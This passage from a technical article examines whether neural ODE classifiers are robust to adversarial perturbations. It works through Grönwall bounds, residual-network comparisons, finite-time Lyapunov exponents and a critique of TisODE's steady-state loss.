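| 3 | 403 | 19.7 | 0.0047 | 0.0025 |
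| 5 | 22,026 | 83 | 0.000085 | 0.000045 |

By T = 5, the pair around 0 has reached −0.83 and 0.83, an 83-fold expansion. This is a severe loss of robustness, but it is far below Grönwall's limit of about 22,000. Part of the gap arises because L = 2 comes from the slope at ±1, where states converge. The slope near 0 is 1, which would give a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The states also slow down as they approach the outer equilibria. Because the pair starts 0.02 apart in an interval 2 wide, its expansion factor cannot exceed 100. Grönwall's limit keeps rising and passes 485 million at T = 10.

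The distance between the trajectories that start at 0.80 and 0.82 shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0000017 by T = 5, within a factor of two of the fastest shrinkage possible with L = 2. By T = 10, both states are within a billionth of 1, and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds them both to exactly 1. The computed trajectories have merged, so they no longer satisfy the non-crossing property. For a classifier, this is harmless or even helpful, because the perturbation has disappeared.

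It matters more to models that need to recover their inputs. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues tested Glow, an invertible image model trained on CIFAR-10, by running it forwards and then backwards. Every reconstruction of a random-noise image contained infinite values, as did 37% of the reconstructions of texture photographs. Glow is not a neural ODE, but the test illustrates how a mathematically invertible map can lose the distinction between inputs in practice.

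The two pairs in the example have the same dynamics, L and T, but their expansion factors differ by a factor of almost a million because they start in different places. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole region cannot reveal this difference, or whether a trained classifier has an unstable point like 0 near its inputs.

### Ordinary residual networks have an upper limit too

Grönwall's upper limit does not restore the contrast that Yan and colleagues draw between neural ODEs and convolutional networks. A residual block whose correction has Lipschitz constant c expands distances by a factor of at most 1 + c, as noted earlier, so for a step of size h the factor is at most 1 + hL. Celledoni and colleagues use this estimate for the expanding layers of their own residual networks. After N steps, the expansion factor is at most (1 + hL)^N. Because 1 + x is never larger than e^x,

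(1 + hL)^N ≤ e^(hLN) = e^(LT), where T = hN

The bound on how far apart N residual steps can move two nearby inputs is at least as tight as the bound for the neural ODE they approximate. If each block has its own weights and its own constant L, the bound uses the product of the blocks' factors 1 + hL. *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks* (2023) includes a proof that residual networks are Lipschitz if they divide each correction by the depth.

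For L = 5 and T = 1, the limits are as follows:

| Number of steps N | Step size h | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | none | 32 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0059 | 131.5 |
| Neural ODE | (continuous) | 0.0067 | 148.4 |

Taking smaller steps over the same total time therefore raises the upper bound. The dynamics dz/dt = 5z reach this bound in every row, so the worst-case separation itself increases.

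The residual network has a positive lower limit of (1 − hL)^N if hL is below 1, and otherwise it has none. Continuity thus adds a guarantee that distinct inputs remain distinct, which a robust classifier does not need.

*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) derives bounds on the gap between training error and test error for both deep residual networks and their continuous versions. These bounds also depend exponentially on the total time, the Lipschitz constant of the activation functions and the permitted size of the weights.

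Yan and colleagues also compared more similar versions of the two architectures on MNIST. They solved the neural ODE with 20 Euler steps of size 0.05, and the other network applied one residual block 20 times with the same weights. They trained both only on unperturbed images. The neural ODE was more accurate against FGSM with a budget of 0.3 (53.4% versus 49.7%) and against PGD with a budget of 0.2 (11.8% versus 4.8%).

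The two networks use the same number of evaluations of f but different total times. Twenty ordinary residual blocks have h = 1, so they correspond to T = 20, while the neural ODE has T = 1. If both had dynamics with L = 1, the upper limit would be 1.05²⁰, or 2.65, for the neural ODE and 2²⁰, or about a million, for the residual network. Training may have compensated by making the residual corrections smaller. Still, the total time changes along with the step size, so the experiment does not show that the neural ODE's advantage comes from continuous dynamics. A better control would multiply each residual correction by 0.05, but that network would differ from the neural ODE as Yan and colleagues computed it only in the time input.

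### The argument from small step size

Chu and colleagues offer an explanation of robustness that does not use non-crossing. They compare an ordinary input with a perturbed one as both pass through Euler steps of size h, and write K for the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. By the same reasoning as above, they show that the error after n steps is at most

(1 + hK)^n · |ε| ≤ e^(nhK) · |ε|

where ε is the initial perturbation. They conclude that a small perturbation has a small effect provided that h is sufficiently small. A residual network has h = 1, which in their words "destroys the upper bound", whereas a neural ODE corresponds to h approaching zero and so keeps a version of it.

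Their proof works for every positive step size h, including 1, because 1 + hK ≤ e^(hK) for all of them. Chu and colleagues write in their conclusion that the bound depends on the Lipschitz constant and is independent of h, yet they maintain that it holds only as h approaches zero. ReLU is continuous, contrary to their argument that it breaks the continuity the theorem requires.

A large step can, however, turn convergence into divergence, as Euler's method did earlier with dz/dt = −25z. Smaller steps would restore convergence, and robustness with it, but only if the exact flow contracts distances. If it expands them, smaller steps reproduce the expansion more accurately.

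Chu and colleagues also tested step size directly by training eleven 56-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, with h ranging from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰, and attacking them with FGSM images made on another network. Reducing h brought no clear robustness, and the networks became difficult to train at the smallest values. Chu and colleagues took this as evidence that residual networks cannot be naturally robust, but it is at least as much evidence against their explanation, which implies that robustness should improve as h shrinks. However, the attacks were very strong, with budgets of 0.1 to 0.5, and might have hidden a modest benefit.

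Their neural ODEs, by contrast, seemed extremely robust. On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.5 reduced their accuracy only to 75.23%, while a 50-layer residual network's accuracy fell to zero. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all those grey images the same label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. PGD must therefore have missed adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the neural ODE also did poorly against Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels and no gradients. Both results point to gradient masking.

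Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, had made a similar case for small steps in residual networks. They assume that, at each block, the corrections for the clean and the noisy input differ by at most W. For a network with D blocks, adding up the differences gives a final distance of at most

ε + h · D · W

Reducing h lowers this limit if the depth D stays the same, but it also shortens the total time, h · D. With D = 100, changing h from 1 to 0.1 shortens the total time from 100 to 10. Increasing D to 1,000 to compensate would return the limit to its old value. Zhang and colleagues recognise that in the extreme case of h = 0, the noise does not grow at all because the blocks leave their input unchanged.

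Their limit grows linearly with time, while Grönwall's grows exponentially, because W caps the difference in the corrections no matter how far apart the states are. It can be stricter than Grönwall's for large perturbations, but it is of little use for very small ones, since it still allows a final distance of h · D · W as ε approaches zero.

In principle, training could cancel a smaller h by making f larger. Zhang and colleagues instead found smaller weights when h was smaller. In a 218-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average weights of the second layer were 51 and 106 in two runs with h = 1, and about 4 in both runs with h = 0.1. But their blocks use batch normalisation, which can rescale a layer's output whatever the size of its weights, so smaller weights do not establish a smaller Lipschitz constant.

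### Limiting the Lipschitz constant itself

A network designer who wants a useful guarantee from Grönwall's inequality has to limit LT. Purohit (2023), in *Ortho-ODE*, does this by building the dynamics from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the Euclidean length of their input. The method starts from a matrix A whose transpose is −A and applies the Cayley transform:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The result Q is always orthogonal, so training can adjust A freely. A convolution corresponds to a very large matrix, which would take a lot of computation to invert. A Fourier transform breaks this matrix into many small ones, and the Cayley transform then makes each one orthogonal.

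Orthogonal layers and ReLU both have Lipschitz constant 1. If the dynamics contain nothing else, L is at most 1, and with T = 1 the expansion factor lies between 0.37 and 2.72. This guarantee limits how much a perturbation can grow, but it also means that the neural ODE can shrink a perturbation by at most 63% and increase the distance between two classes by at most a factor of 2.72. The guarantee does not cover the feature extractor. Purohit assumes that the extractor keeps the original and perturbed features close together.

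Purohit compared the method with a small residual network, an unconstrained neural ODE and TisODE. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Network | No attack | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 0.2 | PGD, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet10 | 91.12 | 17.05 | 30.45 | 1.2 |
| Neural ODE | 82.7 | 38.12 | 49.18 | 12.56 |
| TisODE | 85.30 | 37.46 | 50.34 | 13.1 |
| Ortho-ODE | 85.69 | 36.89 | 50.78 | 11.4 |

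Limiting L made little difference. Ortho-ODE beat the unconstrained neural ODE by 1.6 points against one of these attacks and lost by about 1.2 points against the other two. On MNIST, it was 3 points better against PGD with a budget of 0.2 and 1.5 points worse with a budget of 0.3. Purohit acknowledges that Ortho-ODE does not clearly outperform TisODE, that it was the slowest method tested, and that the orthogonality constraint reduces expressive power somewhat.

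The attack results are also hard to interpret. Every network in the table kept more accuracy against PGD at a budget of 0.2 than against FGSM at 8/255, even though PGD is normally the stronger attack and 0.2 is more than six times 8/255. Either PGD failed to find adversarial examples or the two budgets are on different scales. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a smaller L improves robustness.

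Newer work tries to restrain L without forcing it to be very small everywhere. In *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026) train differential equations that turn damaged photographs of faces into clean ones. One of their designs starts from the damaged photograph with some noise added, so a perturbation of the photograph enters the same way as a perturbed feature enters an ODENet. They derive the same bound, e^L for T = 1, and describe it as sharp in the worst case but possibly far too pessimistic for a particular network.

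Hotegni and colleagues argue that a very small global constant could prevent the network from restoring badly damaged images. They limit amplification in selected parts of the architecture and add a training penalty. For sampled states, they search for a nearby state with a very different velocity and penalise the network only if the ratio of the velocity difference to the distance exceeds a threshold. Their models amplified perturbations less and kept competitive image quality. The penalty encourages stability but does not guarantee it, because it covers only the states sampled in training.

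In their second design, the network receives the damaged photograph as an extra input at every moment and starts from noise that does not depend on it. Two versions of a photograph then share a starting point, but their velocities differ throughout. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant M with respect to the photograph, the final distance is at most

(M / L) · (e^L − 1)

times the distance between the photographs. With L = M = 2, this is 6.4. Keeping L small is no longer enough here, because M sets how strongly the perturbation enters.

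Yan and colleagues were right that L is hard to bound directly. The usual estimate for a network multiplies the Lipschitz constants of its layers, and Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues note that such products tend to be loose. Grönwall's inequality then puts the error in an exponent, so overestimating L by a factor of two squares the bound on the expansion factor. For two-layer dynamics with T = 1, layer constants of 1.5 give L ≤ 2.25 and an expansion factor of at most 9.5, while layer constants of 3 give L ≤ 9 and an expansion factor of at most 8,103.

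Yan and colleagues therefore turned to TisODE, which they designed to control the end states without knowing L.

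## Why separating classes stretches some inputs

The need to separate classes, rather than Grönwall's inequality, forces some nearby inputs apart. A classifier has to send inputs of different classes to different places, so if two such inputs start close together, some part of the network must pull them apart. Any small perturbation in the same region then grows too.

### A lower limit on the stretching

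Suppose that two inputs of a neural ODE start a distance d apart and end a distance m apart. The expansion factor for this pair is m/d. The flow map must also expand some much smaller distance between them by at least as much:

1. Divide the straight segment between the two inputs into N equal pieces, each of length d/N.
2. The flow map sends the division points to a chain of end states. The N links of this chain connect two states that are m apart, so their lengths add up to at least m.
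3. At least one link therefore has length m/N or more. The piece of the segment that produced it has an expansion factor of at least (m/N) / (d/N) = m/d.

Since N can be arbitrarily large, this covers arbitrarily small perturbations. For example, if inputs 0.2 apart must end 2 apart, the flow map multiplies some tiny perturbation between them by at least 10. By Grönwall's upper limit, LT must then be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Ortho-ODE keeps LT at or below 1, so these inputs could end at most 0.54 apart.

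The argument applies to any function, including a whole classifier. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the same point about training data: a classifier that fits two very close training points of different classes has a large Lipschitz constant near them. But we can't tell from the argument where the stretched piece is. The piece helps an attacker only if it lies within the perturbation budget of a real input, and it may instead lie in the gap between the classes.

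### When the flow does not have to stretch

If d is at least as large as m, the argument requires no expansion. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close training images with different labels come to each other. They used the max norm and left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Typical attack budget | Ratio |
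|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

Every ratio is above 2, so an attacker with the stated budget cannot turn two of these images with different labels into the same image. Yang and colleagues also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation up to r. It scores each class by the input's distance from that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most 1, while the correct class leads by at least 2. Building this classifier requires knowing exactly where each class lies, which no training set provides, but it shows that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on such data.

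These are distances between pixels, but the neural ODE in an ODENet starts from features, and the extractor that produces them may narrow or widen the gap between classes. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images of different classes in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are typically well separated in the features of three image networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and SwinV2-T. An extractor like these could leave the neural ODE with little separating to do. Yan and colleagues' small MNIST extractor may separate the classes much less.

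The final distance m can also vary, because two end states can be very close together and still be on opposite sides of a class boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that, for any two-class classifier whose classes form closed sets, there is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 whose sign gives the same labels. Classifying inputs correctly therefore does not by itself require any stretching.

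The usual reason for a larger m is the training loss. Squared error with labels −1 and 1 is lowest when the scores of the two classes are 2 apart. The flow doesn't have to produce this gap by itself, because the last layer can multiply the flow's end states by a constant. *LiST* (2026) notes that dividing a whole network's scores by a number divides its Lipschitz constant by the same number. Suppose the flow takes two inputs that are 0.2 apart to end states that are 0.1 apart, and the last layer multiplies by 20. The scores are then 2 apart, so the classifier as a whole expands the initial distance tenfold even though the flow halves it.

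De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, prove a general version of this tradeoff for a neural ODE placed between two linear layers. When they limit the flow map's Lipschitz constant, the network can still approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, provided that the linear layers' weights are free to grow. If they also fix the size of those weights, the network loses some expressive power. A small Lipschitz constant for the flow map is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless one also checks the linear layers.

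### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

To find out where a trained flow stretches its inputs, one can measure the growth of very small perturbations at each starting point. Let J(t) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics with respect to the state, evaluated along one trajectory. A very small perturbation v of the starting point then obeys the linear equation

dv/dt = J(t) · v

Solving this equation for every direction at once gives a matrix Y(T), with Y(0) equal to the identity, that turns an initial perturbation into the final one. Its largest singular value σ₁ is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*, or FTLE, is the corresponding average rate of growth:

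FTLE = (1/T) · ln σ₁(Y(T))

For the earlier dynamics dx/dt = 5x and dy/dt = −5y, J is the same everywhere, and Y(T) multiplies x by e^(5T) and y by e^(−5T). The larger singular value is e^(5T), so the FTLE is 5. The smaller one, e^(−5T), gives a second exponent of −5, which means that perturbations in the y direction shrink exponentially at rate 5.

An FTLE of λ means an expansion factor of e^(λT) in the worst direction. Grönwall's bounds keep every exponent between −L and L. The argument about separating inputs implies that the FTLE is at least ln(m/d)/T somewhere on the segment.

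Unlike L, the FTLE varies with the starting point. For the earlier example dz/dt = z − z³ with T = 5, it peaks at 1 at the unstable point z = 0, and is 0.65 at z = 0.01 and −0.62 at z = 0.1. In two or more dimensions, such a peak can extend along a curve or surface, and is then called a *ridge*.

### Ridges in trained networks

In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary feed-forward networks of various sizes to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. They computed the FTLE by treating each layer as a time step, and found that it formed a ridge along the boundary between the classes in narrow, deep networks.

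As layers were added, the total expansion on the ridge increased and then levelled off. Storm and colleagues explain that training produces an output difference of order 1 across the typical distance between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary. The ratio of that difference to that distance is m/d. The expansion levelled off at a higher value when the points were denser, and d therefore smaller. These networks stretched their inputs about as much as the data required, which was far less than an upper limit that grows exponentially with depth would have allowed.

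The ridges faded in very wide networks. With enough hidden neurons, training only the last layer can separate the classes, so the hidden weights can stay at their random values.

Storm and colleagues also trained a narrow network with 16 hidden layers on MNIST. The FTLE was small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. Test images with higher FTLEs were misclassified more often. As an attack gradually changed a 9 into a 4, the FTLE started low, rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side.

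Kuehn and Wöhrer did a similar study of neural ODEs in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, published in February 2026. They used 4,000 training points from the "two moons", a pair of interlocking crescents in the plane. The crescents avoid the obstacle that nested circles pose for a flow in the plane. They set T = 10 and used 100 Euler steps of 0.1. Smaller steps and more accurate solvers gave qualitatively the same behaviour.

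They trained with squared error and followed the flow with a linear layer that had two outputs. A single output would have let this layer do more of the separating. They compared two models:

| | Time-invariant model | Time-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Two hidden layers of five tanh units, with fixed weights | One layer of two tanh units, with new weights at t = 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| Largest exponent | Ridge near the decision boundary | Ridge near the decision boundary |
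| Second exponent on the ridge | Positive | Negative |

Both models classified the moons accurately, and both stretched inputs strongly near the boundary. The ridge did not match the boundary exactly, because the FTLE describes only the flow, while the label also depends on the last layer.

The sign of the second exponent distinguishes two ways of separating the classes. In the time-invariant model, small perturbations on the ridge grew in every direction. In the time-dependent model, they grew in one direction and shrank in another, as they do near a saddle point.

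The time-invariant flow had two phases. Near the origin, trajectories spiralled outwards and brought points of the same class together. Farther out, they ran almost straight and carried the two classes in opposite directions. The largest exponents appeared early, but the ridge took about half the integration time to match the boundary's curved shape.

Kuehn and Wöhrer remark that, with time-invariant dynamics, one input can lie farther along the trajectory of another and still receive a different label, because the label depends on where each state is at time T. For example, if dz/dt = 1, T = 1 and the class boundary is at 1.5, an input at 0.4 ends at 1.4, below the boundary, and an input at 0.6 ends at 1.6, above it.

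### Suppressing the early exponents

Kuehn and Wöhrer then tried to reduce the stretching. They added a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant times the average over the training inputs of

max(FTLE up to time T₁, 0.05)

The penalty stops having any effect on an input once its exponent falls below 0.05.

With T₁ = 10, the penalty covered the whole integration. In the time-invariant model, it lowered the exponents almost everywhere and shortened the trajectories, but the classification barely changed. The last layer had adjusted to the smaller distances between end states.

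Penalising only the early motion had more effect. With T₁ = 2 for the time-invariant model and T₁ = 6 for the time-dependent one, the strip of low-confidence predictions around the boundary widened. The time-invariant model also lost the ridge around the origin but still separated the two crescents. A shorter T₁ also saves computation, since the amount needed for the extra gradients grows with the square of T₁.

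Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that early suppression improves adversarial robustness. They support this with plots of the exponents and of the model's confidence, but don't report accuracy under attack. A wider strip of low confidence should reduce the number of confident mistakes, which was their stated aim, and may make attacks easier to detect. It does not by itself raise robust accuracy, which depends on how far each input is from the boundary. Halving the flow's output and doubling the last layer's weights would lower every exponent by ln 2 / T without changing any label.

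### The peak need not lie on the boundary

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, asked when a ridge of high FTLE identifies the decision boundary at all. They studied feed-forward classifiers on data from Gaussian clouds, for which they could calculate the ideal outputs exactly. With two equally common classes, let r be an input's signed distance from the boundary, and let α be the distance between the cloud centres divided by the variance. The ideal score depends on the loss:

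| Loss | Ideal score | Slope at the boundary (α = 2) | Slope at distance 1 | Slope at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, labels −1 and 1 | tanh(αr/2) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy | αr | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both scores change sign at r = 0, so they give identical labels. With squared error, which Kuehn and Wöhrer used, sensitivity peaks at the boundary. With cross-entropy, the more common loss for classifiers, the score is equally sensitive everywhere. Converting this score to a probability brings back the peak, because the conversion flattens near 0 and 1.

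With three classes, even the probabilities can behave differently. Panahi and colleagues found that sensitivity has a local minimum along the part of a boundary close to where all three regions meet. On this part of the boundary, the two tied classes each have a probability between 1/3 and about 0.379.

The state just before the last layer, which corresponds to the end state of a neural ODE, is harder to interpret. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two coordinates:

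h₁ = tanh(x₁), h₂ = tanh(2(x₁ − 1))

The last layer uses only h₁, so the boundary is at x₁ = 0. The expansion that affects the score is 1 there and 0.42 at x₁ = 1. But the expansion of the full state is 1.01 at the boundary and 2.04 at x₁ = 1, because h₂ changes rapidly near x₁ = 1. An FTLE computed from the full state would therefore peak away from the boundary, and much of the growth it measured would not affect the label.

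Their remedy is almost the reverse of Kuehn and Wöhrer's. They fine-tuned a small network on two moons to concentrate expansion at the boundary. After ordinary further training, 924 of 4,813 test inputs had a larger hidden expansion than the nearest boundary point. After their fine-tuning, only 6 did. Test accuracy was about 97% both times. The median estimated distance from an input to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18.

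That estimate divides the score by its local slope, so flattening the score around the inputs raises the estimate even if the boundary does not move. The fine-tuning also penalised changes to the original scores, which tends to keep the boundary in place. Like the wider strip of low confidence, the higher estimate might not mean better resistance to an actual attack. Panahi and colleagues' theorems do not cover neural ODEs specifically, but they show that a high FTLE does not always mark the decision boundary and a low one does not guarantee robustness.

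### Contracting regions around the data

Stretching does little harm if it happens where there are no inputs. In the earlier example, two inputs 0.2 apart must have end states 2 apart. If the flow contracts everything within 0.05 of each input almost to a point, the remaining 0.1 between them must stretch to a length of almost 2. That is an expansion factor of about 20, twice the minimum for the whole segment, but perturbations of up to 0.05 have almost no effect on the end state.

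In June 2026, Álvarez-López, Liverani and Zuazua (2026), in *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs*, proved that neural ODEs can do this for any finite number of regions in two or more dimensions. Their dynamics are a single layer of ReLU units with fixed weights, which receives the time as an extra input. Given separate convex regions, or cells, and a target point for each, they construct a flow in two stages:

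1. During the first two thirds of the integration time, every state in a cell moves towards a chosen point in that cell, at a speed proportional to its distance from the point. This shrinks the cell exponentially into a small ball.
2. During the last third, the flow carries each ball to its target along a path that avoids the other balls. All states in a ball move together, so the distances between them stay the same.

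They then show that a sufficiently wide network can follow this flow closely enough that every cell ends within any chosen distance η of its target. To shrink a cell of width 0.5 into a ball of radius 0.005, for example, the first stage must reduce distances by a factor of 100. If a cell contains every point within ε of a training input, no perturbation of size ε can move that input's end state more than η from the target. Robustness around finitely many chosen points is therefore compatible with Grönwall's inequality and the non-crossing property.

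The theorem leaves the thin layers between cells uncontrolled, and the stretching happens there. If two cells are 0.01 apart and their targets are 2 apart, the gap expands by a factor of nearly 200. The network width that Álvarez-López and colleagues prove sufficient also grows exponentially as the smallest gap shrinks. A test image may fall in one of these layers, or in a cell with the wrong label.

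The construction also doesn't describe what training produces. Álvarez-López and colleagues designed it to study regression and didn't test it against attacks. In their work on weight perturbation, De Marinis and colleagues warn that requiring a neural ODE to contract distances everywhere can substantially reduce accuracy. The construction avoids this loss of accuracy by contracting only within cells, but there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to find such a flow.

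Time dependence is essential to the second stage. If one cell's target lies behind another cell, a time-dependent flow can first move the second cell out of the way. With time-invariant dynamics, the first cell would have to pass through states that already follow other trajectories, which the non-crossing property prevents. Álvarez-López and colleagues illustrated the problem by training flows on checkerboards to send points on squares of one colour to one target and the remaining points to another. The time-dependent model separated the colours on boards with two, three and four squares per side, though less precisely on the largest. A time-invariant model with about the same number of parameters left the colours more mixed as the squares became smaller.

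## TisODE's time-invariant dynamics and steady-state penalty

Yan and colleagues' TisODE, short for time-invariant steady neural ODE, combines time-invariant dynamics with a training penalty on motion after time T. It therefore lacks the time dependence that Álvarez-López and colleagues' construction needed.

### A displaced start as a head start

Without t, the equation becomes dz/dt = f(z). Let z₁ be the trajectory of some input. Suppose a perturbation moves the starting point to where z₁ would be slightly later, at time T'. The perturbed trajectory z̃₁ then follows the same path with a head start of T':

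z̃₁(t) = z₁(t + T')

To prove this, let w(t) = z₁(t + T'). The velocity of w at time t is f(z₁(t + T')) = f(w(t)), so w solves the equation. Both w and z̃₁ start at z₁(T'), and each starting point has only one trajectory, so w and z̃₁ are the same.

For example, if dz/dt = 0.5z, the trajectory that starts at 2 reaches 2.10 at t = 0.1. An input that starts at 2.10 ends at 3.47 when T = 1, the same value the first trajectory reaches at t = 1.1.

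The identity fails if the dynamics depend on time. Under the earlier dynamics dz/dt = 1 − 2t, the trajectory that starts at 0 reaches 0.16 at t = 0.2 and −0.24 one time unit later, at t = 1.2. But a trajectory that starts at 0.16 at t = 0 is back at 0.16 at t = 1.

At time T, the original and perturbed states differ by the distance between two points on the original trajectory:

‖z̃₁(T) − z₁(T)‖ = ‖z₁(T + T') − z₁(T)‖

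Yan and colleagues consider only points that the original trajectory visits by time T and that lie within a small distance ε of its start. T' is then at most T, so the motion over the whole interval from T to 2T limits the difference:

‖z̃₁(T) − z₁(T)‖ ≤ ‖∫ |f(z₁(t))| dt‖, integrating from T to 2T

The bars around f take the absolute value of each coordinate. Without them, a state that moved away after T and returned by 2T would seem not to have moved. The right side depends only on the original trajectory, so the bound can be computed without knowing the perturbation. The bound can be loose. In the example with dz/dt = 0.5z, the end states differ by 0.17, but the bound is 2.14.

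### The steady-state loss

The penalty adds up these bounds over the training set:

L_ss = Σᵢ ‖∫ |f(zᵢ(t))| dt‖, integrating from T to 2T

Here zᵢ is the trajectory that starts from the features of the i-th training sample. Yan and colleagues call L_ss the *steady-state loss*, after the fixed point where a stable system settles, and give it a weight of 0.1 in the training objective. They reason that if this loss is small, all displaced starting points on an input's trajectory end near the input's own end state. They conclude, "Consequently, the model is robust."

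During training, the solver has to continue to 2T to compute the loss. With T = 1 and Euler steps of 0.1, this means 20 evaluations of f for each image instead of 10. The trained network can stop at T, so classifying an image takes no more evaluations than it would without the penalty.

### Which perturbations the argument covers

The shift identity applies only to perturbations that land on the input's own trajectory, which in the MNIST network is a single curve in a space of roughly 10,000 dimensions. A perturbation in a random direction typically has about 1% of its length along the trajectory's initial direction, and an attacker can choose a direction that leaves the trajectory.

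The perturbations the argument covers may even be impossible to produce by changing an image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the feature extractor's outputs form a set of at most 784 dimensions in a space of roughly 10,000. The trajectory starts in this set but need not stay in it. If it leaves immediately, no nearby point on the trajectory corresponds to an image, and the argument covers no attack on the pixels.

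The argument also covers only forward displacements along the curve. An input displaced backwards by T' ends where the original was at time T − T', before the penalised interval begins. This gap matters less, because a state's speed can change by at most a factor of e^(LT') over a time T'.

Finally, the argument covers only perturbations that move the starting point to somewhere the trajectory visits by time T, so it covers fewer of them as the dynamics slow down. If the state stays within 0.01 of its start during that time, the argument covers no perturbation larger than 0.01. Slowing the flow therefore lowers the steady-state loss but also makes the loss relevant to fewer perturbations.

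### What removing time from the dynamics achieves

Time-invariance does not improve Grönwall's bound. The derivation compared the velocities of two states at the same moment, so for a given L and T, the limits are the same whether or not the dynamics depend on t. The time-invariant dynamics dz/dt = 5z still multiply every distance by 148.

In fact, any time-dependent neural ODE can be rewritten as a time-invariant one by adding a coordinate s that serves as a clock:

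dz/dt = f(z, s), ds/dt = 1

If the clock variable s starts at 0 for every input, every z(T) is the same as before, so the distances between them are too. TisODE has no clock variable, which restricts the flows it can learn, but many of those it can learn still expand distances.

Time-invariance does, however, make the steady-state loss harder to evade. A time-dependent network could multiply distances by nearly 148 before time T, then rapidly switch its dynamics off, and its loss would still be close to zero. TisODE cannot switch off at a set time because its velocity at any given point is the same before and after T.

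### Slow motion does not keep neighbours together

The steady-state loss measures the size of f along one trajectory, but whether neighbouring trajectories separate depends on how f changes between them. Even where f is almost zero, it can change steeply nearby.

Consider the dynamics

dx/dt = −5x, dy/dt = 5y

with T = 1 and an input at (1, 0). The state slides along the x-axis, reaching 0.0067 at time T and 0.00005 at 2T, so the steady-state loss is about 0.007. Now perturb the input to (1, 0.01). By time T, the y coordinate has grown from 0.01 to 1.48. The original input's loss is still 0.007, because its trajectory has not changed.

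If the second equation is dy/dt = −5y instead, the trajectory from (1, 0) and its loss stay the same, but the perturbation of 0.01 shrinks to 0.00007 rather than growing 148-fold. The loss at this input therefore doesn't show whether the flow shrinks or amplifies perturbations.

| Dynamics, with T = 1 | Steady-state loss from (1, 0) | Largest expansion factor |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −5x, dy/dt = −5y | 0.007 | 0.007 |
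| dx/dt = −5x, dy/dt = 5y | 0.007 | 148 |
| Rotation by half a turn per unit of time | 2.83 | 1 |
| f = 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rotation has by far the highest loss in the table, even though it leaves every distance unchanged. Minimising the loss would therefore discourage a harmless flow.

The loss gives information about perturbations in one direction, along the trajectory. By the chain rule, a state's velocity obeys the same linear equation as a very small perturbation, dv/dt = J(t) · v. A very small perturbation along the trajectory is therefore multiplied by the ratio of the final speed to the initial speed. For the input at (1, 0) in the first example, the speed falls from 5 to 0.034, so such a perturbation shrinks to 0.0067 times its initial size.

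Even in this direction, a low final speed is reassuring only if the initial speed was higher. With dz/dt = z − z³ and T = 5, a state that starts at 0.01 speeds up from 0.01 to 0.26, so small perturbations of this input grow 26-fold, yet its steady-state loss is only 0.17.

The loss also depends on the scale of the features. If the extractor's output and the flow's paths both become ten times smaller, the last layer can compensate with larger weights, as it could for Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty. The steady-state loss is then ten times smaller, but every image is exactly as easy to attack as before. Weight decay discourages larger last-layer weights, so training may not shrink the features much, but the size of the loss is still hard to interpret on its own.

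### Dynamics that do nothing

Kang and colleagues extend their identity-map objection to TisODE by setting all the weights of f to zero, so that f = 0. The dynamics are then time-invariant and the steady-state loss is zero, but the layer still passes every perturbation through unchanged. They conclude that the steady-state constraint does not guarantee robustness either.

The identity map does not amplify perturbations, unlike the example that amplifies them by a factor of 148. With f = 0, the classifier is the feature extractor followed by the linear layer. This is an ordinary convolutional network, so the neural ODE makes it neither more nor less robust. The example refutes the claim that Yan and colleagues' conditions make a network more robust, but not the weaker claim that they prevent the neural ODE from making it less robust. The flow that stretches y refutes the weaker claim as well.

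Setting f = 0 also minimises the steady-state loss, so during training only the classification loss can push f away from zero. If a powerful extractor has already separated the classes, the network can classify well with almost no flow, and the penalty favours this solution.

Yan's thesis, completed a year after Kang and colleagues published their objection, repeats the derivation of TisODE and the weight of 0.1. Its review of related work does not discuss the objection.

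### Non-crossing prevents a complete stop

The non-crossing property prevents TisODE from reducing the steady-state loss to exactly zero for any input whose state moves. If the loss were zero, the velocity would be zero from T to 2T, so z(T) would be an equilibrium. A state that starts at an equilibrium stays there, and trajectories that start at different points cannot meet, so the state could be at this equilibrium at time T only if it had started there.

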